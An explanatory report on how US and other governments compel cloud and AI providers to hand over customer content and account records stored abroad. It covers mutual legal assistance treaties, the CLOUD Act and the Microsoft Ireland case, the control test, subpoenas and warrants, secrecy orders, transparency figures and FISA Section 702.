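# Government demands for cloud and AI customer records held in other countries

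## What the records are and why their location does not settle who can demand them

Cloud computing means renting someone else's computers over a network. Providers such as Microsoft and Google build data centres in many countries and sell storage and processing time in them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) buy very large amounts of that processing time to train their models and run them for the public. Cloud providers keep records of who rents their machines, and AI companies keep records of who uses their chatbots and what those users type. Police forces, intelligence services and export-control officials want such records, which are often stored in another country.

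An official who wants records held in another country can ask that country's government for help, or bypass it and order the company to produce the records, wherever it keeps them. The United States put the second method into law with the CLOUD Act of 2018, and Chinese law gives officials their own ways to make companies cooperate. The effectiveness of such an order depends far more on the kind of record and the state's power over the company than on where the record is stored.

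### Content and account records

Content is whatever a customer writes, stores or runs on a provider's machines, such as emails, files, chatbot prompts or the weights of a model (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). Account records are what the provider knows about the customer, such as name, address, bank card, log-in times, network addresses and amount of use. AI companies use the same distinction to sort government requests. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts text and files entered into or produced by its services as content, and names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as non-content. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* likewise treats prompts and responses as content and a user's name and email address as non-content.

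A compute-customer file, the record that a seller of computing power keeps on who rents its machines, consists of account records. A proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, shows what one might hold. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, lists the fields: legal name, address, email, phone number, the means and source of payment, and the network address, date and time of each log-in. Providers would also have had to identify the people who own a corporate customer. The identity rules for banks do not require the source of payment or the network address, so this file would have been fuller than a bank's. It was only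 a proposal, but a rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes customer checks a condition of some chip exports to China, and the recipient has to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The law protects content more strongly than account records. Shurson (2025) explains in *Investigative Jurisdiction* that in the United States a court clerk or a licensed attorney can issue a subpoena for account records, whereas content requires a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. Microsoft applies the same rule to other governments, asking for the local equivalent of a subpoena or a warrant. The difference in protection is greater when the request comes from abroad. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops US providers from giving content to a foreign government unless the two countries have a special agreement. But the Act restricts disclosure of account records only when the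 recipient is a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American one, so a US provider may voluntarily give foreign police a customer's name and log-in history. Shurson suspects this is a drafting accident, since it gives foreign police easier access to these records than American police have.

Governments mostly ask for account records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for them and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the previous half-year. Proton VPN, a Swiss service that hides its users' network addresses, is an extreme case. CyberInsider reported in July 2026 that it had received 458 binding orders since 2017, all seeking to identify who had been using a particular server at a particular moment. Proton VPN identified nobody because it does not keep the logs needed to do so.

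These records matter politically because they identify customers. Advanced computing is scarce and expensive, so a list of who rents it, and how much, comes close to a list of who is building serious AI, including a rival state's laboratories and the competitors of a firm that the government favours. A list of chatbot users with payment cards and log-in times can identify a pseudonymous journalist or a dissident drafting a leaflet as easily as a fraudster. AI companies already trace users for their own purposes. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to romance fraudsters, to people connected with Chinese police, and to covert propaganda efforts, one of which tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI was looking for abuse of its product, but a government with the same records would choose whom to look for.

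### The parties to a demand

Suppose a customer in Accra rents processing time in a data centre in Lagos. The provider is the company that sells the customer this service. It may have a parent company in, say, the United States, and a local operator may run the building and machines for it. Nigeria is the host state, meaning the country where the data centre is located. The United States is the home state, meaning the country whose law governs the provider or its ultimate parent. If American prosecutors demand the customer's records, Nigeria is also a third country, meaning a host state that is neither the one making the demand nor the customer's own.

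Two states can give the same provider conflicting instructions. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Regulatory-Command Asymmetry* describes such a conflict over data about Nigerian residents. Nigerian data protection law regulates the company that handles the data, while a US order to the parent company covers whatever the parent controls, including data its subsidiary holds on machines in Lagos.

The records may also be spread across several countries. Shurson imagines an American company, CloudMail, whose Irish subsidiary controls the data of British accounts. CloudMail stores the text of emails in Iceland, with some copies in Britain, and account holders' names and phone numbers in Ireland. If London police serve an order on its London office, the evidence could arguably be located in any of the four countries. Schwartz (2018), in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, describes the "Data Shard" cloud,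 which goes further by splitting data into pieces and continually moving them among data centres. Google ran such a system, and a US magistrate judge who had to rule on a warrant for its data remarked that "no one knows which country to ask."

AI chips, unlike emails, stay in one place, but the records of who rents them may be kept in a billing system at the provider's headquarters. The data centre's address is therefore a poor guide to where those records are. The Cross-Border Data Forum, in its guide to the CLOUD Act, complains more generally that the place of storage may have no connection to a case except that a provider chose to put the data there.

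### Making rules and enforcing them

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct, for instance because the effects fall on its territory, because a foreign company aims its services at people there, or because the offender or the victim is one of its nationals. But it cannot enforce those rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. France, for example, can make it a crime to defraud a French citizen from overseas, but it cannot send its police to search an office overseas without such consent. The classic statement of this limit is in the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory.

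An order to a company fits this scheme badly. Police in Paris can serve an order on an office in Paris without any officer crossing a border, yet someone may have to copy a file from a server in Dublin to comply. Shurson, like most scholars, counts the order as enforcement because the state is compelling the company under threat of sanctions. Courts in the states that issue such orders have tended to hold that the enforcement happens in their own territory. American courts have held since 1982 that a subpoena to a company present in the United States covers its documents wherever they are.

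Belgium's highest court reasoned similarly when Yahoo refused a prosecutor's demand, arguing that it was an American company. The court observed that no Belgian official had to leave Belgium. Yahoo had to deliver the information in Belgium, so failing to deliver it was an offence committed there. Yahoo had also submitted to Belgian law by doing business with Belgian users, and the communications in question had taken place in Belgium.

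In practice, a state can enforce an order without foreign police when the company has offices, staff or assets on its territory. It can fine the company, prosecute managers who live there, or shut the company out of its market. A company with no such presence can often decline to comply.

Courts differ in how much presence they require. A US court must have personal jurisdiction over the provider, which depends on the provider's contacts with the United States. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* explains that a foreign company may fall under federal jurisdiction because of its US business as a whole, even if its ties to any single state would be too weak. A head office abroad therefore does not guarantee protection from a US order. Proton says that it responds only to requests approved by the Swiss authorities, and that Swiss law forbids it to answer foreign governments directly. A company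 with little to lose outside Switzerland can maintain that position more easily.

### Asking the other government

The older way to get these records is for one government to ask another. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), each party agrees to gather evidence for the other's criminal cases, using its own law and courts. Shurson gives the example of a murder in Paris with a French victim and a French suspect whose emails are held by an American provider.

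French authorities investigating a murder send their request for a French suspect's emails to the US Department of Justice, where the Office of International Affairs checks it against the treaty and American law. The office often has to write back for more facts. A US government lawyer then applies to an American court for a warrant, and an FBI agent swears to the facts in the application. If a judge finds probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime, the agent serves the warrant on the provider. Contractors remove anything the warrant does not cover from what the provider sends, and the department then forwards the rest to France.

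This takes a long time. In December 2013, the President's Review Group reported to the White House that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and some took considerably longer. A Council of Europe committee that looked at cybercrime cases in many countries in 2013 and 2014 found response times of 6 to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*.

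Those figures are old, and one part of the American process has become faster. According to the Department of Justice's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), the FBI once needed 12 to 18 months to return results. After it set up a dedicated unit, it averaged about four months for each item in a request between December 2016 and May 2020. That average excludes the time that lawyers and courts spend before the FBI's stage.

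The audit's other findings were less favorable. The Office of International Affairs considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one attorney, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 attorneys on the two teams that handle incoming requests had more than 150. In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024) still described growing piles of requests.

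Understaffing explains only part of the delay. Staff told the auditors that foreign authorities struggle with the probable-cause standard, and that many can justify a court order for account records but not a warrant for content. Some of the delay therefore comes from a safeguard working as intended. Under the treaty process, the state that receives a request can refuse it, and one of its judges must approve the disclosure before foreign police get the data.

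### Ordering the company instead

When the order goes straight to the company, the host state's justice ministry does not see it, its judges do not review it, and the state may never learn that the records have left. If a court examines the order, it is a court of the state that wants the records, and it applies that state's tests. Only the company is then in a position to object, and it has its own licences, customers and legal bills to think about. It may also be punished whether it complies or refuses. A Belgian appeals court held Skype, then a Luxembourg company, to a Belgian order even though Luxembourg law prohibited the disclosure.

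Companies now make decisions that government ministries used to make. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, an Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and an American one serves most others. A foreign government seeking data from the American company must in some cases use a treaty or a similar channel. In other cases, OpenAI may accept the foreign order directly if it would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law and human rights norms. OpenAI's staff must judge which route applies.

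Shurson defends direct orders, within limits. In the Paris murder, the United States has almost no interest of its own, and months of American procedure protect nobody in particular. Such an order is also not an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, because it coerces a company rather than coercing the state over its own policy choices. Direct orders are harder to defend when police in one country want data about a citizen of another country whose law forbids the disclosure. In those cases, Shurson would have courts weigh the two states' interests and sometimes decline to order disclosure. The investigating state would also need jurisdiction over both the crime and the provider.

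This argument is persuasive for the Paris murder, but less so for a file of compute customers. When an order seeks one suspect's emails, a court can examine that person's ties to the investigating state. An order for the names of everyone who rents machines in Lagos would cover companies, universities and perhaps ministries from a dozen countries, and Nigeria would almost certainly care about it. Shurson's limits also assume a crime has been committed, but a regulator or an intelligence service may want the list before it suspects anyone on it.

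## How the US CLOUD Act reaches data stored abroad

Before 2018, American courts disagreed about whether a US warrant could make a company hand over emails it stored in another country. Congress ended the disagreement with the CLOUD Act, which grew out of a dispute over one customer's email account. Under the Act, whether a company must hand over data depends on its control of the data, wherever the server is.

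### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, federal investigators obtained a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer they suspected of drug offences. Microsoft handed over what it held on American servers but refused to hand over emails on a server in Ireland. According to Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, Microsoft argued that the government should go through a channel between the two countries, such as a mutual legal assistance request.

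The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act, the part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 that governs access to stored emails and customer records. The Act did not mention data stored abroad, so the courts had to decide whether to treat the warrant like a traditional search warrant or a subpoena. A traditional search warrant lets officers enter a place and seize things, and it has geographical limits. A subpoena orders the recipient to hand things over, and courts had long enforced subpoenas for papers kept overseas. A warrant for a provider's data resembles both. A judge must find probable cause, as for a search, but the company's staff retrieve the emails and no officer has to be present.

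A magistrate judge and then a district judge in New York ruled for the government. The district court treated the order as a hybrid that, like a subpoena, covered whatever the company controlled, regardless of location. On appeal, Microsoft's lawyers compared emails to the contents of a customer's safe-deposit box at a foreign bank branch. They argued that a court can make a bank produce the branch's transaction records, because those are the bank's own books, but cannot make it bring the contents of the box to the United States.

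The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, agreed with Microsoft in 2016. Courts presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the 1986 Act. They reasoned that Congress had deliberately chosen the word "warrant" and accepted a warrant's territorial limits. They set the bank cases aside, noting that depositors have no protectable privacy rights in a bank's records of their accounts. This reasoning protected emails stored in Ireland, but it gave much less protection to customers' names and card numbers.

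One of the judges, Gerard Lynch, voted for Microsoft but doubted that the result was good policy. He did not think a provider's choice of server should put emails beyond the law's reach. He also did not want prosecutors to be free to obtain any customer's emails, whatever the customer's nationality and however minor the crime. He asked Congress to balance these concerns.

At least five federal courts in other parts of the country rejected the Second Circuit's reading, so for a time, whether a warrant reached data stored abroad depended on where prosecutors applied for it. Hemmings and colleagues point to the investigation of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. In February 2018, the FBI could not get Gmail data that Google stored outside the United States. In April, after the CLOUD Act took effect, it obtained a new warrant.

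The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, and Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor asked whether Congress should deal with the matter instead. Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March as part of a large spending bill. In April the Court declared the case moot without ruling on the reach of the 1986 Act.

### The rule Congress wrote

The central provision is a single sentence, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose content, and any record about a customer, within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States". It creates no new kind of order, so officials need the same subpoena, court order or warrant for a file in Dublin as for one in Virginia. The provision covers customer records as well as content, although the earlier litigation was about content.

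The Act did not change the ordinary test of jurisdiction, so a foreign company that does enough business in the United States can still receive an order. Amazon Web Services' *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* gives the example of a provider headquartered in the European Union with operations in the United States. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* goes further and says a foreign provider may come under the Act simply by offering services over the internet in the United States.

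Both companies have a commercial reason to stress this, because they compete with European firms that advertise their independence from American law. The warning is fair for a rival with an American office or many American customers. It is weaker for a firm with only slight contacts with the United States, such as a website that a few Americans use.

The company must also provide one of the two kinds of service that the Act covers. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as Gmail does. The U.S. Code defines a "remote computing service" as providing computer storage or processing to the public over a network. Renting out processors to any paying customer fits that definition, whether the customer uses them to run a payroll or to train a language model.

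Some companies may fall outside the statute's definitions. A data centre that a company runs for a single AI developer under a private contract may not be a service "to the public", and a landlord who supplies only the building, power and cooling does not provide processing. Prosecutors can still serve ordinary subpoenas on these companies, and their customers lose the protection of the statute's limits on what officials can demand and how.

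### Which data a company controls

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control". The phrase comes from the federal rules of court procedure, and Hemmings and colleagues expect judges to borrow the case law on those rules. Possession and custody seldom cause argument, since a company either holds a file or does not. Control is harder to determine. Some courts ask whether the company has a legal right to the data, while others ask whether it can get the data in practice.

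Hemmings and colleagues combine these approaches in a graph, with legal control on one axis and day-to-day control on the other. A company with complete legal control of data will probably have to produce it even if its staff never touch it, and so will a company that handles the data every day, even if someone else owns it. Partial control of both kinds can together be enough to require a company to produce the data.

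An American company controls the files of its own London branch, and almost certainly those of a wholly owned London subsidiary, because it can direct the subsidiary to send them. Microsoft provides its services in the European Union through an Irish company, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, which with its subsidiaries owns or leases all of Microsoft's European data centres. On this analysis, the Irish company's separate legal existence does little to protect data from an order served on the American parent.

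Control is harder to predict when ownership is partial. Hemmings and colleagues suggest US banking law as a guide, since it treats 25 percent of a class of voting shares as control and presumes that a holder of less than 5 percent lacks control. They concede that 25 percent might not be enough if a majority owner objected. Shared management can also establish control. In 2007 a federal court in Missouri ordered an American subsidiary to produce documents held by its German parent, because the two firms had interlocking management and the subsidiary had obtained documents from the parent before.

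Contractors can also have control of their clients' data. In a 2019 case, a federal court in Alaska found that a company providing database services to the state had possession and custody of the database, even though the state objected to disclosure. Under European data protection law, the state would have been the "controller" and the company only a "processor", but the American test depends on actual access rather than on who decides how the data may be used. A court is far less likely to find control if the company has never looked at a client's database, even if its contract allows it to.

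The outcome is less certain when officials serve a subsidiary with an order for its parent's files. In 1988 an appeals court held that a subsidiary did not control its foreign parent's documents merely because the two shared an executive. In 1986 a trial court had found that a subsidiary did control its parent's documents, in a case where the subsidiary was the exclusive American seller of the parent's products. It is therefore harder to obtain a foreign cloud company's data through its small sales office in California than to obtain Microsoft's Irish data through Microsoft. However, a court can order the foreign parent directly if the parent itself does enough business in the United States.

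The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the Act, says the analysis is the same regardless of corporate structure. Hemmings and colleagues disagree because judges have treated structure as one of several factors. They also expect judges to read "control" more narrowly when the company is a bystander, as a cloud provider usually is, than when it is a suspect with a reason to hide evidence.

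In the earlier example, a customer in Accra rents machines in Lagos from a provider with an American parent. If the customer's name and card number are in the parent's billing system, the parent has them in its possession, so there is no need to establish control. If only an independent Nigerian operator keeps the machine logs, whether the parent controls them depends on what the contract lets it collect and whether it does so in the ordinary course of business.

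### Subpoena, court order and warrant

Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out the kinds of legal process that American officials can use to obtain them. With a stronger kind, officials can also get everything that a weaker kind would allow.

| Process | Standard | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena from a grand jury, a trial or an agency with a statutory subpoena power | For a grand jury, possible relevance to the investigation; no judge's approval in advance | Name, address, telephone records, session times, length and type of service, network address, card or bank account number |
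| Court order under section 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" giving a judge reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Any other record about the customer, but in practice no content |
| Warrant | Probable cause, as found by a judge | Content |

The statute lets officials use a subpoena, its weakest form of legal process, to get records that closely match those the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted cloud providers to keep on foreign customers. These include a customer's identity and means of payment, which matter most to anyone compiling a list of who is building AI. The main omission is who owns a corporate customer, and officials would probably need a court order to get that information.

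With a subpoena, US investigators could also learn what type of service a university in Accra had bought, when the service began, and when staff had logged in. They would probably also need a court order to get a detailed record of how many chips each of the university's jobs used.

A grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, does not need probable cause to demand documents. Agencies can use administrative subpoenas where a statute gives them that power. The provision on subpoenas, unlike the one on court orders, does not mention a criminal investigation, so a regulator with that power could use one before it suspected anyone of a crime. Microsoft tells customers in its summary of the Act that US law enforcement must obtain "a warrant or court order subject to judicial approval". That is accurate for content, but Microsoft acknowledges later in the same document that a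 subpoena is enough for subscriber information.

The statute does not expressly ban demands for many customers' records at once, such as a whole customer list, though it refers to the records of "a subscriber to or customer of such service", in the singular. Courts commonly limit subpoenas by asking whether the material is relevant, and whether the demand describes it with reasonable particularity and covers a reasonable period. A judge can also narrow a section 2703(d) order for records that are "unusually voluminous". Microsoft requires every demand to name specific accounts or identifiers. An order for the records of everyone who rents machines in Lagos would therefore be open to challenge, but the provider would have to bring the challenge.

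The rules for obtaining content are stricter in practice than in the statute. The 1986 provisions still let officials use a subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer, to get emails more than 180 days old and files held by a remote computing service. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email. The Justice Department then began using warrants in its own prosecutions.

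Model weights probably count as content. For remote computing services, the statute covers material the customer sends and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. Weights that a customer trains on rented machines with data it uploaded come close to that description.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's records of its depositors' transactions belong to the bank and have no constitutional protection. But in *Carpenter* (2018) it required a warrant for the location data that telephone companies collect from their customers' phones. A defendant might argue that long, detailed usage logs are as revealing as location data, though that argument would be much harder to make for a name and a card number.

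Before they have any of these orders, officials can ask a provider to preserve the records it holds. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if officials renew the request. Section 2713 extends this duty to data stored abroad. Anthropic counted seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025.

### Subpoenas outside the statute

Banks, chip resellers and data-centre landlords also hold records that identify buyers of computing power, and most of them provide neither communications nor computing to the public. US authorities can use ordinary subpoenas to obtain their records. The case law on foreign business records began with drug-money cases, long before the CLOUD Act.

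In the early 1980s, a federal grand jury served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. The subpoena sought financial records about two people and three companies from branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign law forbade it to produce them, and a court held it in contempt. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, weighed the competing national interests and upheld the contempt order in 1984. The judges thought that a formal request to the foreign courts would frustrate the grand jury's work, because prosecutors would have to show that the documents were necessary or relevant.

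The Second Circuit had applied a similar principle in 1983 to Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company under investigation for tax evasion. A grand jury served the company's New York subsidiary with a subpoena for the Swiss parent's records of oil deals. The court found that it had jurisdiction over the parent, because any tax offence would have involved the subsidiary and taken place partly in the United States. The parent could not withhold the documents on the ground that they were in Switzerland, because the test was whether it controlled them. Government lawyers relied heavily on this ruling in their case against Microsoft thirty years later.

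Congress extended the method for banks in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General can subpoena any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, which is an account at another bank that it uses to receive and make payments. The subpoena can cover records about that account that the bank keeps abroad. If a company in Accra pays for computing power in dollars, US authorities may be able to subpoena its bank even if they can't demand records from its cloud provider.

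The Justice Department limits its own use of these powers because foreign governments object strongly to subpoenas that conflict with their laws. Prosecutors need written approval from the Office of International Affairs, which considers how indispensable the records are and whether a treaty request would work. AWS describes two later policies that apply to cloud providers. Since 2017, the department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself, except in special circumstances. Since 2023, prosecutors have also needed the office's approval before obtaining an order for evidence they know is abroad. These policies restrain federal prosecutors in practice, but the department can change them without asking Congress, and they do not bind state and local police.

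### Whether the Act gave officials more power

The U.S. Department of Justice says the Act "simply codified" the law and practice from before the 2016 Microsoft ruling, and that it gave American investigators no new authority to acquire data. The department also cites the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires members to have the power to compel providers in their territory to disclose data the providers control, wherever it is stored.

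Many Europeans criticized the Act. The French government said that it harmed France's digital sovereignty, and French companies feared that it would help Americans spy on their businesses. Under the Act, US officials must serve an order on a company, which then retrieves the data. Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, was therefore wrong to write that it gave Americans "direct access to European databases".

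A better objection is to the Justice Department's claim that the Act codified an existing power to get content stored abroad. When Congress passed the Act, prosecutors in New York could not use a warrant to do this. Hemmings and colleagues observe that the Act expanded the department's power if Microsoft would have won in the Supreme Court, and confirmed it if the government would have won. Swire had predicted a government victory, and most federal courts that had considered the question agreed with the government.

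The department's account is convincing for customer records. Courts had been enforcing subpoenas for business files abroad for more than thirty years, and the Second Circuit left those cases standing. For content, the Act reversed the law in an important part of the country and removed the risk that the government would lose in court elsewhere. Congress also did not adopt the balance Judge Lynch had asked for. Section 2713 applies regardless of the customer's nationality or the seriousness of the offence.

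### Challenging an order

The Act takes the customer's nationality into account only in a special motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the order. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(h), a provider may file this motion if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "United States person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider must file within 14 days of being served with the order, unless the government agrees to an extension or the court grants one.

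A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States and its own law gives providers similar rights to object. Under such an agreement, each side's authorities can send orders directly to the other's providers. Microsoft lists two countries with agreements, the United Kingdom and Australia. Ireland is not one of them, so Microsoft could not use the motion today if the Irish email case arose again. A provider could not use it over a conflict with Nigerian law either.

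The motion is also limited to orders for "the contents of a wire or electronic communication". A provider cannot file it against a subpoena for a customer's name, address, log-in times or bank account number, even if the customer is British and British law forbids the disclosure.

When a provider challenges an order, the court can cancel or narrow it only if it finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's connections with the United States, the importance of the evidence and the chance of getting it in time by less damaging means. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over.

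The CLOUD Act's motion to challenge a request covers only the laws of two countries and one type of data. For everything else, Congress said only that it was leaving unchanged comity, the judge-made doctrine under which courts weigh foreign interests. AWS therefore describes the Act too broadly when it tells customers that the law recognised a provider's right to challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws or national interests.

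Providers also face little legal risk in American courts when they comply, since section 2703(e) bars lawsuits against them for disclosures made under a valid order. Customers have more reason to challenge a demand, but they can do so only if they learn of it in time. In *In re Application of the United States of America for an Order*, Judge O'Grady (2011) rejected such a challenge from Twitter users whose account records the government wanted for its WikiLeaks investigation.

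### Secrecy orders

Officials who obtain account records under section 2703 do not have to tell the customer. The provider may do so, and Microsoft's policy is to notify customers before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or there is an exceptional reason to withhold it, such as danger to someone's life.

Under section 2705 of the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), a court can issue a secrecy order, or gag order, that forbids a provider to tell anyone about a demand. The court must have reason to believe that disclosure would endanger a person, prompt a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, lead to witness intimidation, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation.

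Microsoft received 1,823 secrecy orders in the second half of 2025, 1,473 of them from federal authorities. The orders were attached to 32 percent of the US demands. ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year* reports that the company told a congressional committee it had received up to 3,500 secret demands a year over five years, many of which it considered unjustified. At an annual rate, the latest half-year count is in line with the top of that range.

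These secrecy orders also generally stop providers from telling foreign governments about a demand. The CLOUD Act makes an exception for qualifying governments, which a provider may tell about a demand for the content of their nationals' or residents' communications. The exception does not cover account records or other countries. Under a secrecy order, neither the customer in Accra nor the Nigerian government would learn from the provider that American officials had the file.

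### How often officials obtain data from abroad

The CLOUD Act did not lead to a large increase in US warrants for content stored abroad, at least at Microsoft. In the first half of 2018, when Congress passed the Act, Microsoft received 4,948 demands from US law enforcement for the data of consumers, meaning people who use services such as Outlook.com and Xbox. Of these, 133 were warrants for content stored outside the United States. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 demands, including 115 such warrants.

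The figures for enterprise customers, which include businesses, governments and universities, are much smaller. Microsoft received 190 requests about them from police forces worldwide in the second half of 2025, and had to provide information in 94 cases. In the same period, it gave American law enforcement content that three non-American enterprise customers had stored outside the United States, one of them in the European Union or the European Free Trade Association. There had been one such customer in the first half of 2024 and five in each of the next two half-years. None of the disclosures in the second half of 2025 involved content from an enterprise's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

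Microsoft says these cross-border disclosures make up 0.008 percent of the demands it receives. The percentage is small partly because the total includes demands from every country, most of them about ordinary consumers. Three foreign customers with data stored abroad accounted for a noticeable share of the 31 disclosures of enterprise content that Microsoft made to American law enforcement in the second half of 2025.

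Amazon's cloud business reports that it has not given the US government any enterprise or government customer's content from outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. Google has reported requests about enterprise cloud customers separately since 2020, as Chavez (2020) announced in *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data*. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* lists these requests by period and shows how often Google disclosed information and whether the requests came through diplomatic channels, but not where Google stored the data.

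Google counts a cloud-computing account as "enterprise" only if the customer pays through offline invoicing, which excludes a start-up that rents machines with a credit card. Microsoft includes anyone with an Azure subscription. These counts also omit demands under American intelligence law, because companies may publish those only in broad ranges.

The largest gap is in account records, because Microsoft's and Amazon's figures for data abroad cover only content. Amazon's published figure would still be zero even if it gave American prosecutors the name, payment details and log-in history of every foreign company that rents its machines abroad. Account records made up 49 of Microsoft's 94 enterprise disclosures in late 2025, but Microsoft does not report how many of those customers were foreign or where it kept their records. Among consumer requests from all countries, Microsoft disclosed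 only account records in about 16,800 cases and content in about 1,400.

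## US intelligence powers over cloud providers

American intelligence agencies have their own powers to demand data from the companies that the CLOUD Act covers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies obtain the messages and files of foreigners abroad, and national security letters let the FBI obtain account records. Neither requires a judge to approve the demand for a particular customer's data.

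### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States because of their political views. The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified. Under the original procedure, known as Title I, the government must show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration complained that it had to obtain too many individual orders for people abroad who used American providers. Congress responded in 2008 with Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

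Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write certifications, which they must renew every year. Each one describes a category of foreign intelligence and comes with rules for choosing targets and handling what agencies collect. If the court approves the category and the rules, the agencies pick the targets themselves, and the government can send providers directives ordering them to help for up to a year.

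The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists four approved categories: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. In February 2025, the court had refused the drugs certification because two agencies' rules for handling Americans' information were too loose.

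The agency may target only a "non-US person" whom it reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have or communicate foreign intelligence. It must record in writing its reasons for selecting each email address or telephone number. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024. FISA orders based on probable cause covered about 606 targets that year.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defends the Section 702 programme. His *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* describes the targets as spies, terrorists and hackers, among others. The legal test is wider, because foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American security or foreign policy, and a target need not have done anything wrong. An engineer in Accra who rents machines for a foreign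 government's AI programme could easily qualify. A private company with no connection to a state would be harder to fit into any of the four categories.

Companies can also be targeted, but a corporation formed in the United States generally counts as a US person. A start-up in Accra that incorporated in Delaware to attract investors therefore could not be targeted, while a competitor incorporated in Ghana could be.

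The law also forbids bulk collection. An agency has to select particular accounts, so it could not lawfully use Section 702 to demand the names of everyone who rents machines in Lagos.

For a CLOUD Act warrant, a judge has to find probable cause about a particular account, whatever the customer's nationality. Section 702 targeting depends mainly on nationality, and no judge reviews the individual target. A Section 702 directive can also require more work from the provider than a warrant does. According to emptywheel, a blog on national security law, it can demand technical assistance as well as content, and can cover data in transit as well as data stored in the cloud. anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute over searching Americans' data* (2026) reports that Apple tells its users a FISA court order can also require subscriber information and connection records.

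A provider can ask the FISA court to change or cancel a directive, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. The customer will probably never learn of the directive. If prosecutors want to use FISA material against someone in court, they have to tell that person. They gave such notice in 12 criminal proceedings between 2023 and 2025, none of which involved information from Section 702. A 2022 executive order, written largely to meet objections from the European Union's highest court, lets people in qualifying countries ask for a review of their complaints.

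### The 2024 definition of a provider

The government can send a Section 702 directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". From 2008 this term covered telephone companies, messaging services, companies that sell storage or processing to the public, and other communications companies with access to their users' messages. Section 702 therefore applied to the big cloud companies from the start.

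One company persuaded the FISA court that a service it provided fell outside the definition, and the court's appeal panel agreed. The published opinions conceal the company's identity. As emptywheel reads them, the company offered at least two kinds of service and seems to have contested directives for only one. The judges applied the definition to each service separately, so a company could count as a provider for only part of its business.

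The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act changed the definition in April 2024. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section now includes any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excludes entities that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or places to eat. The Act also added custodians to the people the government can compel, who already included a provider's employees and agents.

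The government has never said publicly what kind of company won the case. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group that opposed the change, notes that the *New York Times* identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that it is widely believed to be one.

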